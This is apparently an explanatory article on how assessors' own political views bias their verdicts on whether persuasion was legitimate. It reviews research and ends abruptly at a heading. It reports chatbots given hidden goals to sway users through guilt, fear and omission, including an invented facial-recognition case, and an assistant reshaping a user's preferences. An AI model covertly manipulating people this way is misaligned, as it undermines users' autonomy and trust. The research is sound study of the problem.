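# Myside and partisan bias in judging whether persuasion was legitimate

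## What assessors of persuasion judge and how their own views can enter

Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate the same material more favourably when it supports one's own stance. A stance is the position that a person holds, or a message defends, on a contested question. When the stance follows a political party or an ideology, the bias is usually called partisan bias. Psychologists have studied myside bias mostly in people who weigh arguments and evidence for themselves. It can also affect an assessor, which is a person or an AI model that judges a persuasive exchange in which it took no part. The assessor gives a legitimacy verdict, a judgment of whether the persuader used fair means.

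Research on AI has created a steady demand for judgments about whether persuasion was legitimate. Chatbots can shift voters' preferences between candidates, as Waldron reported in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), and a developer or regulator who learns that a model persuades people will want to know how.

### Why researchers ask outsiders

The target is the obvious person to ask whether persuasion was manipulative, but may not have noticed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often reserve the word "manipulation" for influence that works without the target's full awareness or understanding. In the experiment behind *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated manipulative agents and other agents similarly for soundness and informativeness. Klenk wrote in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*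 (2024) that users have a "questionable track-record" of discovering manipulation. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), researchers built an interface that marks manipulative tactics while the user chats, and afterwards asked users what goal the agent had seemed to pursue.

People who noticed an attempt to influence them may no longer object to it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, which it does better by soothing her worries about health than by nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling fine about it and endorsing what the assistant did, although she would have called it manipulative at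 the start. If she is asked at the end, the influence has helped to shape her answer. Relying on her initial view can also mislead, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy habits of thought that he would in time have come to doubt. A therapy chatbot that followed his initial preferences would encourage those habits.

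Outsiders have gone through none of this, which is the reason to ask them, and several research groups now do. For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained annotators rated whole conversations for manipulation on a scale from one to five. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had crowd-workers and university professors label single chatbot messages for manipulative cues.

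Outsiders judge influence partly by where it led. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently wants never to see them, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would always want to. An outsider may trust Bob's current preference and discount the later one as a product of illegitimate influence. But influence with exactly the same mathematical structure can look desirable if the material is different, for example if it consists of lessons in a language that Bob resents until he can speak it. The sense that someone has wronged Bob therefore comes at least partly from the content, about which outsiders have their own opinions.

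### Four questions about one transcript

An assessor can ask four different things about a persuasive exchange, and easily slides from one to another.

- Did it work? The answer lies in the target's beliefs or behaviour before and after.
- Is the conclusion true or, for a policy, right?
- Are the arguments good? Argument quality means how well the reasons given support the conclusion.
- Were the means fair? A legitimacy verdict answers this question alone.

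The answers to these questions can differ for the same attempt. If a chatbot gets a smoker to quit by inventing a scan result, the attempt works and the conclusion is right, but the argument is worthless and the means are illegitimate. An honest campaigner for a bad tax, by contrast, can argue fairly, even rather well, and convince nobody.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. They define process harm as any attempt to circumvent or weaken a person's capacity to reason, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm requires that the person change a belief or behaviour and that the change damage their own interests. They measured the process by the share of chatbot messages that contained manipulative cues, and the outcome by changes of belief and by acts such as agreeing to sign a petition. The share of messages with manipulative cues did not consistently predict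 these outcomes. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) draws a similar distinction for election campaigns, between whether outreach changes minds, which is well studied, and whether people regard its tactics as legitimate, which researchers have largely neglected.

Instructions to assessors are often less careful. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), annotators read two debates and chose the speaker who "presented the more persuasive arguments". One annotator could answer by guessing the effect on other people, another by noticing the effect on herself, and another by grading the logic. The question does not cover fairness, so it would be a mistake to treat the choices as evidence that the persuasion was fair. In the human study for *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), annotators rated how reasonable it was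 for one AI model to change its belief as much as it did after reading another's messages. It is hard to judge that without some idea of what the model ought to have believed, so annotators' own views on the issue can enter the rating.

The law also mixes judgments of means and outcome. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A regulator therefore has to judge the outcome before condemning the means.

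Assessors may sometimes be unable to judge a means of persuasion without relying on their own view of the issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to drop a plan and tries, among other tactics, to make her feel guilty about it. Most people would call that a guilt trip, but if the plan is seriously immoral, perhaps Tonya should feel guilty and Irving has not manipulated her. Two assessors can therefore disagree about whether he manipulated her because one thinks the plan wicked and the other thinks it harmless, without either confusing fairness with truth.

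### What a legitimacy verdict rests on

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most of the proposals into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each has difficulty with some clear cases. For example, the trickery account does not cover nagging, and the pressure account does not cover trickery that involves no pressure. In practice, a verdict usually rests on a few considerations. An assessor can settle some of them from the transcript and the persuader's instructions, but others require a view about the dispute itself.

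| Component | What the assessor checks | Does it need a view about the facts of the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the persuader's factual claims true? | Yes |
| Omission | Did the persuader leave out something that the target needed to know? | Yes |
| Disclosure of intent | Did the target know that the persuader wanted to move them, and which way? | No |
| Pressure | Did the persuader nag, shame, threaten or hurry the target? | Mostly no, but yes for claims that time is short |
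| Appeal to emotion | Did the feeling fit the situation? | Yes |
| Freedom to disagree | Could the target object, get an answer and refuse? | Mostly no, but yes for whether the answer met the objection |

Omission is hard to judge because every persuader leaves something out. David Rand, a senior author of the election experiments, warned in Waldron's report that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Godber and Origgi (2023), in *Telling Propaganda from Legitimate Political Persuasion*, do not require a fair persuader to present both sides or cite all the evidence. Health officials who promote a vaccine may leave out the extremely low risk of a blood clot, provided that their case reflects the balance of the evidence. This rule seems sensible, but it means that an assessor who believes clots are common will see a cover-up in a leaflet that another assessor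 finds exemplary.

Assessors' own views can also affect how they judge appeals to emotion. Godber and Origgi defend a French advertisement from 2020 in which a family ignores the rules on physical distancing to celebrate an elderly relative's birthday, and days later she is in hospital. They consider it legitimate because the feeling directs viewers' attention to relevant facts. Someone who thought distancing useless would reply that there were no such facts and that the advertisement only frightened people. Philosophers who treat manipulation as trickery count a belief as faulty if it is false and an emotion as faulty if it does not suit the situation. Some of them ask whether the persuader regarded the belief or emotion as faulty, which the assessor has to guess. Others ask whether it really was faulty, which the assessor can answer only by taking a side in the dispute.

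Disclosure is easier to judge. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the chatbots had covert goals, and anyone who compares their instructions with the conversation can see what the target did not know. Persuasion can be open and still unfair, though, as when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone.

Ready-made lists of bad tactics shrink the assessor's discretion without removing it. Akbulut and colleagues used eight cues:

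- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- inducing doubt about one's environment
- inducing doubt about one's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- a false sense of urgency or scarcity

An assessor can often recognize pressure to conform from the wording alone, but to call urgency false, the assessor must know how urgent the matter is. Similarly, a message that raises doubts about a public agency might be manipulation or a fair warning, depending on how the agency has behaved.

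### One exchange, two assessors

In an invented case, a town is deciding whether its police may use live facial recognition cameras at the railway station. Dana, a resident, tells a chatbot that she is unsure because of false matches, and mentions that her daughter commutes. The chatbot has instructions, which Dana cannot see, to win her support. It writes that police in a neighbouring town made forty arrests in three months with such cameras, including one of a man wanted for rape. Dana asks about innocent people. The chatbot replies that an officer checks every match before stopping anyone, and adds, "Your daughter uses that station. Wouldn't you want someone looking out for her?" Dana says she supposes she is in favour, then. The chatbot replies, "It's your call, and plenty of sensible people disagree."

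Priya, who supports the cameras, and Martin, who opposes them, both assess the exchange. Its direction is the side it is meant to move its audience towards, which here is support. The exchange is therefore congenial to Priya, because its direction matches her stance, and uncongenial to Martin.

Priya and Martin react differently to the chatbot's figure of forty arrests. Priya reads on, because the figure is about what she expected. Martin stops to ask how many scans led to those arrests, how many of the arrests led to a charge, and how many of the forty people the police would have caught anyway. These are good questions, and Priya could have asked them too. She probably would have if the chatbot had argued the other way and cited forty wrongful stops. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) describes such uneven scrutiny, in which people try to undermine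 evidence that contradicts their beliefs.

Martin and Priya read the same transcript, and each then fills in from memory what the chatbot left out. The argument cards that Akbulut and colleagues wrote for British participants on this same policy give a fair idea of what each remembers. Martin remembers that police have jailed innocent people after false matches and that the systems can be less accurate for women and people of colour, so the chatbot's omission looks to him like concealment. Priya remembers that the systems can help find missing children and terrorist suspects in crowded stations, and if anything she thinks the chatbot undersold its case.

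To judge the line about the daughter, an assessor has to guess why the chatbot included it. Klenk argues that manipulation rarely shows in the words themselves, since "you promised to give it to me!" can belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. On Klenk's account, influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and the choice of means is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. The hidden instruction reveals the chatbot's goal, but not whether it mentioned the daughter because her safety is a reason or because mentioning her would work. Priya takes the line as a reason because she believes the cameras would protect the girl, while Martin, who doesn't believe this, takes it as a tactic.

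The assessors' last step is to label and rate the chatbot's persuasion. Priya finds the chatbot a little pushy, gives it two out of five for manipulation, and reads "It's your call" as a sign of respect. Martin calls it manipulative, gives it four, and reads the same sentence as a sales tactic. Both could defend every step of their assessment to a supervisor.

The two scores do not prove bias, because Martin may be a strict rater. Human annotators for *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation by language models, differed so much in their scoring habits that the researchers had to standardise the scores before analysing them. Akbulut and colleagues' experts and lay raters agreed no better than chance on a small set of difficult messages. Martin would show myside bias only if he accepted the same tactics when a chatbot used them to argue against the cameras.

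Even then, the cause would be uncertain. Martin may want the chatbot to be in the wrong and keep looking until he finds something. This is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Or he may have no such wish and may only have read more than Priya about false matches. His prior belief, meaning how probable he thought a claim was before he read the exchange, would then make "an officer checks every match" sound unlikely from the start.

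## How agreement changes the perceived quality of an argument

Priya and Martin scored the same transcript differently, but that doesn't show whether either of them was biased. Psychologists test for bias by keeping the material the same and changing only the side it supports. Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979) did this with two invented studies of the death penalty.

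### The same method with opposite results

Lord and colleagues chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each of the 48 read about one study that found the penalty deters murder and another that found it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the experimenters varied which design went with which result. The students read the findings, then the methods and some criticisms, and rated the quality of each study on a scale from −8 to 8.

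Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, compared the original ratings with those of 118 people who completed the same procedure online in 2014.

| How well the researchers had done the study | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Study that found no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
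| Gap in favour of the congenial study | 3.1 | 1.8 | 3.24 | 2.81 |

In both years, both sides preferred the study that supported their view, though the opponents in 1979 rated even that study slightly below zero and thought the other one much worse.

The materials made it easy for readers to apply uneven standards. In one version that Guess and Coppock used, researchers compare ten pairs of neighbouring states and find that in eight pairs the state with the death penalty has the higher murder rate. Critics object that ten different pairs might have given the opposite result. The objection would be just as strong if the state with the death penalty had the lower murder rate in eight pairs, so a reader should give it the same weight in both versions.

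Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, because their students said they had become more extreme after reading both studies. Guess and Coppock reproduced this result too, but they reject the conclusion because everyone in the original experiment read the same mixture of evidence and there was no control group. When they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. Someone can evidently call a study shoddy and still be moved by it a little, so a low rating for argument quality is poor evidence that the argument failed to persuade the rater.

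### Belief against evidence

Lord and colleagues compared studies of similar quality, so they could not measure how much agreement matters compared with a real difference in quality. Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied this in 1997 using one-sentence arguments, whose strength they checked against the ratings of eight philosophers. Participants' beliefs predicted their ratings better than the strength of the arguments did, according to the summary in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024).

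Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, ran three experiments with arguments more like those people meet on social media. The experiments were published in *Cognition*, and Hedrih (2025) described the methods in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. The arguments covered ten contested American topics. Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence for their conclusion, for example that the US gun homicide rate is 25 times the average of 22 comparable countries. Bad arguments restated the conclusion in other words or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the first two experiments, the psychologists had 49 people, mostly Democrats, compare the good and bad versions side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

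In the first experiment, participants rated eight claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S.", from extremely false to extremely true. They then rated the quality of arguments on those topics. They could tell the good arguments from the bad ones, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their rating roughly three times as much as its quality did.

The second experiment tested whether the procedure itself had caused the bias, since people who have just stated their beliefs may assume that the experimenter wants them to use those beliefs. Half of the participants therefore rated the arguments first and stated their beliefs afterwards. The results were the same in either order, so recording assessors' stances at the start does not seem to create the bias.

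For the third experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann recruited nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and replaced the varied bad arguments with two kinds. Some relied on the endorsement of a well-known figure. Others were inconsistent, with some sentences supporting the conclusion and others opposing it. One inconsistent argument, which Deans-Browne and colleagues used in a companion experiment, begins with the claims that abortion is safe and that women who cannot get one face difficulties. It then switches to the claim that abortion treats human lives as disposable, before returning to women's bodily autonomy and concluding that abortion should stay legal.

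The psychologists were surprised that participants rated the inconsistent arguments above the appeals to authority. On each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their own leaning. If one order had read better, both groups would have preferred the same version.

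Deans-Browne and Singmann's figure of three times compares the maximum effect of belief with the maximum effect of quality, so it describes people at opposite ends of the belief scale. In the companion experiment, with 152 participants, each step on the seven-point belief scale moved the quality rating by about 0.325 points on a six-point scale. The six steps from one end to the other add up to 1.95 points, compared with 1.45 points between a good argument and an appeal to authority. But two people one step either side of neutral would differ by only 0.65 points, less than half the effect of quality. The ratio also depends on how bad the bad arguments are, and would presumably shrink if the experimenters used complete nonsense. The claim in the abstract of the *Cognition* paper is more cautious, that the role of belief is "at least as large" as that of quality.

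Belief and argument quality also seem to affect ratings separately. In the companion experiment, disagreement lowered the ratings of good, inconsistent and authority-based arguments by about the same amount. An assessor who dislikes a conclusion may therefore rank two arguments for it correctly but misjudge how one of them compares with an argument for the other side. However, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) reports an early analysis that sorted the ratings into just two categories and found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad. Deans-Browne and Singmann suspected that the statistical model's assumptions caused the different result.

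### What might make a congenial argument look better

Deans-Browne and his co-workers had an attractive explanation. An argument on a familiar topic reminds readers of other things they know, and if they agree with it, much of what comes to mind will support it. They then credit the argument with evidence they supplied themselves. Priya did something like this when the chatbot's case for the cameras reminded her of missing children and terrorist suspects.

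If remembered knowledge merges with the text, people should later have trouble telling the two apart. They should recognise more of the congenial statements they read, and also falsely recognise more congenial statements they never read. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*. They had 112 Americans rate eight arguments and then gave them a surprise memory test. For each argument, participants saw ten statements and said how sure they were of having read each one.

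Belief again affected ratings of argument quality, which differed by 1.2 points between the ends of the belief scale and by 0.68 points between good and inconsistent arguments. Belief had no consistent effect on memory. The predicted pattern was absent for good arguments and weak for inconsistent ones, where the most and least congenial statements differed by only about a quarter of a point on a six-point confidence scale. The psychologists concluded that remembered knowledge is not the general cause of belief's effect on the quality ratings.

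Their test was fairly demanding, though. A reader can draw on outside knowledge while judging an argument and still remember that it was not in the text. Priya could know that the chatbot never mentioned missing children and still feel that it had a strong case. The experiment counts against the idea that people confuse what they read with what they already knew, but less clearly against the idea that their prior knowledge affected their ratings.

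Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues suggest another process for difficult material. When people cannot easily tell whether the evidence supports a conclusion, they may answer the easier question of whether they believe the conclusion, without noticing the switch. This would fit the odd success of the inconsistent arguments, which make little sense on a careful reading.

Both explanations are mainly about what happens when readers agree, whereas the uneven scrutiny described by Edwards and Smith affects arguments that readers reject. In two experiments, people spent longer on such arguments and judged them weaker as a result. Most experiments report only the gap between ratings of congenial and uncongenial arguments, so they cannot separate a bonus for congenial arguments from a penalty for uncongenial ones. The two effects need different remedies. If Martin looks too hard for faults, some of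 the faults he finds will be real, and the remedy is to get Priya to look equally hard. If Priya credits the chatbot with evidence it never offered, she has to learn not to do that.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from motivated reasoning and how much from differences in what people know. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* (2026) reports that Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski studied both sources in partisan judgments of misinformation and concluded that differences in knowledge only partly explain those judgments. Hubeny added that few effective interventions address the motivated part.

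### When the reason belongs to the other party

In all these experiments, whether an argument was congenial depended only on its conclusion. But people can share a conclusion for different reasons, and some reasons are strongly associated with one party. *The partisan penalty*, a 2026 preprint, reports four studies with 4,406 participants, who rated the quality of reasons for and against political statements they had endorsed or rejected.

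In three of the studies, participants gave lower ratings to reasons from the other party, even when they agreed with the stance those reasons supported. People who only leaned towards a party did this, as did those who called themselves Democrats or Republicans. Since the two parties' reasons differed in content, these studies alone could not show whether participants disliked the reasons or the people who gave them. In the fourth study, the researchers attached different party labels to the same reason. The ratings depended on the label and reversed when the researchers swapped the labels.

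Suppose that a chatbot in the invented town argues against the cameras by saying that government has no business tracking law-abiding citizens. Martin opposes the cameras because of false matches, and he may associate talk of intrusive government with a party he can't stand. If so, he could rate the argument lower because it sounds like an opponent's, even though he agrees with its conclusion. An assessor's stance on the issue therefore only partly predicts what the assessor will find congenial.

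Exploratory analyses in the preprint suggest that the penalty depends partly on feelings about the other side. It was smaller among people with warmer feelings towards the other party and larger among people whom disagreement made angry. The researchers had not set out to test these patterns, which are better treated as hypotheses for further study.

### The size of the effect across 51 experiments

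Single experiments vary a great deal, and famous ones tend to have large effects. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 experiments with 18,815 participants, all in the United States. They included only experiments in which people evaluated material that was identical, as far as possible, except for whether it favoured the left or the right. They left out experiments with persuasive essays that differed substantially between the two sides, because people might rate such essays differently for good reason.

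The average effect was a correlation of r = .245 between how congenial the material was and how favourably people rated it. If equal numbers of people rate the congenial and uncongenial versions, the usual conversion to standard deviations is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.49 / 0.97 ≈ 0.5

so the two averages lie about half a standard deviation apart. Suppose that ratings on a six-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The congenial version would then score about 0.6 points higher. If ratings follow a bell curve and one draws a congenial and an uncongenial rating at random, the congenial one will be higher about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no bias.

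Congeniality accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings (.245 squared). The rest comes from everything else that makes ratings differ, such as strictness, mood and misreading. The 6% still matters because averaging ratings partly cancels out differences in strictness, but not a lean towards the same side, however many like-minded assessors a researcher adds.

The pooled effect of half a standard deviation is compatible with the larger effects in Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiments, which compared people at the extremes of belief on a particular claim. Most of the pooled experiments sorted people by party or general ideology, which puts mild and strong partisans in the same group. In some of them, participants judged scientific studies, policies, or the behaviour of politicians and protesters rather than arguments.

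The 51 effects varied widely around the average, from .001 to .696, and the experiment by Lord and colleagues was near the top at .643. Ditto and colleagues estimated that 95% of true effects in experiments of this type lie between .003 and .486, or from practically nothing to more than a full standard deviation. They tested five possible reasons for the spread, including the topic, the type of participant and whether the experimenters varied the content or its supposed source, but none made a statistically significant difference. Researchers therefore can't correct ratings on a new topic by subtracting a known amount of myside bias.

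The true average may also be somewhat lower than .245. The 42 published experiments averaged .266, while the nine unpublished ones averaged .139, which is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was still clearly above zero in the unpublished group, and other checks gave no sign that small experiments with weak results were missing. But the gap is a reason not to treat half a standard deviation as a safe minimum.

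### Whether one side is more biased

Ditto and colleagues first surveyed 951 visitors to a website about morality. Democrats thought the average Republican was much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the reverse. In the pooled experiments, liberals and conservatives showed nearly equal bias (r = .235 and .255, respectively). The average difference within experiments was .009, which is indistinguishable from zero.

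Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, denied that this shows liberals and conservatives to be equally biased. The original researchers had mostly wanted to show that partisan bias exists, and had chosen their issues, procedures and materials for that purpose. A topic on which both sides have strong and opposite feelings, like the death penalty, suits that purpose. Baron and Jost argued that these choices systematically led researchers away from topics on which one side is more biased, so the resulting average is weak evidence about politics at large. They wanted a sample of issues large enough to represent the whole range of ideological disagreement. They also argued that the effect is not an irrational bias, since prior beliefs can properly affect how people evaluate new information.

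Ditto et al. (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied that the original researchers' lack of interest in comparing liberals with conservatives was an advantage. Most had not reported separate results for the two groups, so they had little reason to make them look equally biased. If their choice of topics did lean one way, it could just as easily have made conservatives look bad, because most social psychologists are liberals and people have trouble noticing their own side's lapses. Nobody knows how to list all political issues to draw a representative sample from them, but the pooled experiments did cover many of the most heated, including abortion, gun control, immigration, health care and global warming.

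To compare how biased two groups are, a researcher has to give both an equal motive and an equal opportunity to be biased. Equally strong preferences need not produce equal bias, because Democrats might judge a policy on its content while Republicans rely on which party proposed it, or the other way round. The experiments could have revealed such a difference, but on average they did not.

I find nothing in either argument that would license a claim about a particular topic.

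Individual experiments often departed from the equal averages for liberals and conservatives. In one on the Zika virus, conservatives showed a clear bias (.208) and liberals almost none (.026). In one on gun control, liberals favoured the congenial study (.270), while conservatives favoured the uncongenial one (−.248). In the five experiments that sorted people by their attitude to the issue, conservatives averaged .421 and liberals .168, although the difference between methods of sorting fell just short of statistical significance. Ditto et al. came to regret the question of which side is more biased, and recommended asking when, how and in whom the bias appears. The equal averages are a reason to expect bias on both sides in a study of persuasion about one policy, but not to assume equal amounts.

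### Whether intelligence protects

Hiring clever assessors seems unlikely to solve the problem of bias. Psychologists, many of them in Stanovich's laboratory, have repeatedly tested whether cleverer people are less biased, and the results are discouraging.

In one experiment, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same figure about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The figure was the real one for the Explorer. Students above the median in intelligence showed as much bias as students below it.

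When students rated arguments about abortion that experts had judged to be about equally strong, they strongly favoured their own side, regardless of their intelligence. In other experiments, students criticised flawed research. Those with greater verbal ability reasoned better overall, but they were just as biased as other students against results they disliked.

Intelligence does help when instructions explicitly tell people to set their beliefs aside. A typical logic task asks them to assume that everything that is smoked is good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, then to judge only whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. More intelligent people are better at ignoring what they know in these tasks. The likely explanation is that they are more able to suspend their beliefs but no quicker to notice that they should. Giving people a definition of argument quality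 may not be enough to prompt them to do so. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues told participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, and belief still had the larger effect.

Most of this research used university students, whose abilities cover a limited range, so it might have missed a weak link between bias and intelligence. Ditto et al. cite an experiment by Kahan and colleagues in which participants had to work out what a table of numbers showed. The more sophisticated reasoners showed greater partisan bias, presumably because people who are good with numbers are also good at finding reasons to distrust them.

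## How agreement changes verdicts on methods of influence

In politics, complaints about a tactic often depend on who is using it, even though an assessor who misjudges the quality of an argument could in principle still recognise an unfair tactic. One example is the nudge, which steers people's behaviour without forbidding options or changing what they cost, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out. When David Cameron's government took up nudging in Britain, most of the complaints came from the left, and a headline in *The Guardian* read "Brits' minds will be controlled without us knowing it". When Barack Obama's administration set up a similar unit, the complaints came mainly from the right, and a commentator on Fox News called it "propaganda and mind control".

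### The same nudge for a liberal or a conservative goal

Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, tested whether people object to nudges themselves or to what governments use them for. In their first study, 462 American adults read neutral descriptions of five nudges, including automatic enrolment, prompts to make a concrete plan, and messages about what other people do in the same situation.

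Each description of a nudge came with one of five examples. Two examples, getting more poor people to claim food stamps and getting more pupils to attend classes on safe sex, were meant to appeal to liberals. Another two, getting more rich people to claim tax breaks on capital gains and getting more pupils to attend classes on intelligent design (the idea that living things had a designer), were meant to appeal to conservatives. The fifth mentioned no particular goal. Every participant saw each nudge and each example once, but the researchers paired them at random, so one person might read about using messages about other people's behaviour to promote food stamps and another about using them to promote tax breaks.

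The researchers reminded participants that the technique could serve many other policies, then asked for their opinion of it as a general approach, "putting this particular example aside". Participants rated on five-point scales how much they supported the technique, how much they opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they found it. The researchers averaged the six answers into one score. Support and opposition are not judgments of legitimacy, but the answers to all six questions were closely correlated.

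The example used to illustrate a nudge affected how participants rated it. Those who called themselves very liberal rated a nudge 0.62 standard deviations higher when the example had a liberal goal than when it had a conservative one. Very conservative participants rated it 0.26 standard deviations higher when the goal was conservative. The pattern appeared for all five nudges.

Three further studies tested only automatic enrolment, and two of them recruited people with power over policy.

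| Participants | What the researchers varied | Preference for the liberal version among the very liberal (standard deviations) | Preference for the conservative version among the very conservative (standard deviations) | p-value of the partisan pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 US adults | Liberal or conservative goal | 0.62 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| 355 US adults | Obama or Bush administration | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
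| 107 senior state and local officials | Food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
| 48 US mayors | Safe-sex or intelligent-design classes | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.079 |

The second study kept even the goal constant. Participants read about a real law that encouraged companies to enrol their employees automatically in retirement savings plans. Some were truthfully told that the Bush administration had enforced it, and others that the Obama administration had. Liberals thought less of automatic enrolment if they had read that the Bush administration enforced the law, and conservatives thought less of it if they had read that the Obama administration did.

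The officials in the third study were about to start a course at the Harvard Kennedy School, and 76% of them said they had the authority to affect public policy directly. The mayors filled in a one-page survey at a conference. Both groups seem at least as biased as the public.

These figures are estimates from straight lines fitted to all the participants' answers, so the one for a very conservative mayor depends heavily on what the other mayors said. With only 48 mayors, the pattern did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (a p-value below 0.05). The result for Bush and Obama is also fragile. Tannenbaum and colleagues excluded 73 people who already knew of the law, and including them raises the p-value from 0.05 to 0.12. The exclusion is reasonable, since someone who knows the law is unlikely to be swayed by hearing who enforced it, but the evidence for an effect of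 the sponsor is weaker than for an effect of the goal.

It would be a mistake to read the first row of the table as proof that liberals are more biased. The fitted line rises by 0.88 standard deviations (0.62 + 0.26) over the six steps from very liberal to very conservative, or about 0.15 per step. Three steps from the liberal end, at "moderate", it still shows a preference of about 0.18 for the liberal versions:

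0.62 − 3 × (0.88 / 6) = 0.18

The liberal examples were slightly more popular overall, perhaps because few people of any politics are enthusiastic about tax breaks for the rich. This difference in popularity adds 0.18 to the liberals' figure and takes 0.18 from the conservatives'. Without it, both would be 0.44. The straight line makes the two sides equal by construction, so it cannot be used to tell which is more biased.

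All participants in these studies were told to ignore the example and rate the nudge as a general tool, so there was no comparison group without that instruction. The instruction may have reduced the bias somewhat, but it clearly did not remove it. This suggests that asking assessors to disregard the cause may not be enough to get impartial verdicts on persuasion.

### Answering an easier question

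Tannenbaum and colleagues think the bias could be a case of attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one instead. Asked whether automatic enrolment is manipulative as a general approach to policy, people may answer according to how they feel about food stamps or George W. Bush, which is easier to judge. Deans-Browne and his co-workers suggested much the same explanation for how people judge confusing arguments.

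If this is right, people's opinions of the goal should predict their opinions of the method. At the end of each study, participants said how they felt about the goal or politician they had read about, and these feelings did predict their ratings of the nudge (r = 0.29). The correlation is modest and does not prove this explanation. Because these questions came last, some participants may have adjusted their answers to match what they had just said about the nudge. Others may have reasoned that a government willing to use a technique for something they disliked would do so again, which is relevant to whether governments should have that technique.

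The control condition in the first study gave the example without a goal, and the one in the second credited enforcement of the law to "lawmakers". Without a partisan cue, political orientation was not reliably related to ratings of the nudges (r = 0.00 in the first study and −0.06 in the second), and people mostly rated them favourably. Liberals and conservatives therefore didn't start with different standards for nudges, but their verdicts differed once they knew whose purpose the nudge served. This is why researchers have considered removing such cues.

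Some people do object to nudges on principle. Tannenbaum and colleagues measured this with six statements about the role of government, such as "It's not the government's business to try to protect people from themselves". Participants who agreed more with these libertarian statements gave the nudges lower ratings when the description mentioned no goal (r = −0.22, about 5% of the variation in ratings). When the description mentioned a goal, this correlation shrank to −0.10 (1%), while participants' opinion of the goal correlated with their ratings at 0.30 (9%). Evidently, many people who would have judged the method by a general principle relied on it less, or not at all, once they had a concrete goal to consider.

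People assessing AI persuasion nearly always have a specific cause in mind. If Priya answers "Was the chatbot manipulative?" based on her feelings about the cameras, she may sincerely believe she has judged the chatbot. She and Martin could hold the same general views about manipulation and still reach different verdicts, which a questionnaire about those views would not predict.

The results may not extend to every method of influence. Surveys have found that people dislike mandates and bans more than nudges, even when the mandates serve more acceptable goals, so opinions about coercion seem to depend less on the goal. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that nudges especially invite suspicion because they often work without people noticing. If so, the bias should be stronger for a chatbot with a hidden goal than for one that openly campaigns, though their studies did not test this.

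These studies also leave it unclear whether people judge a method more leniently when they agree with its goal or more harshly when they disagree. *Mind the Gap* reports both effects for political violence, a far more extreme method. Americans rated how justified violence was on a seven-point scale. Compared with a version that named no party, they rated violence against the other party as more justified and violence against their own party as less justified. Average ratings stayed below the midpoint in every version, so most people were making exceptions to a general disapproval of violence.

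### One video of a protest

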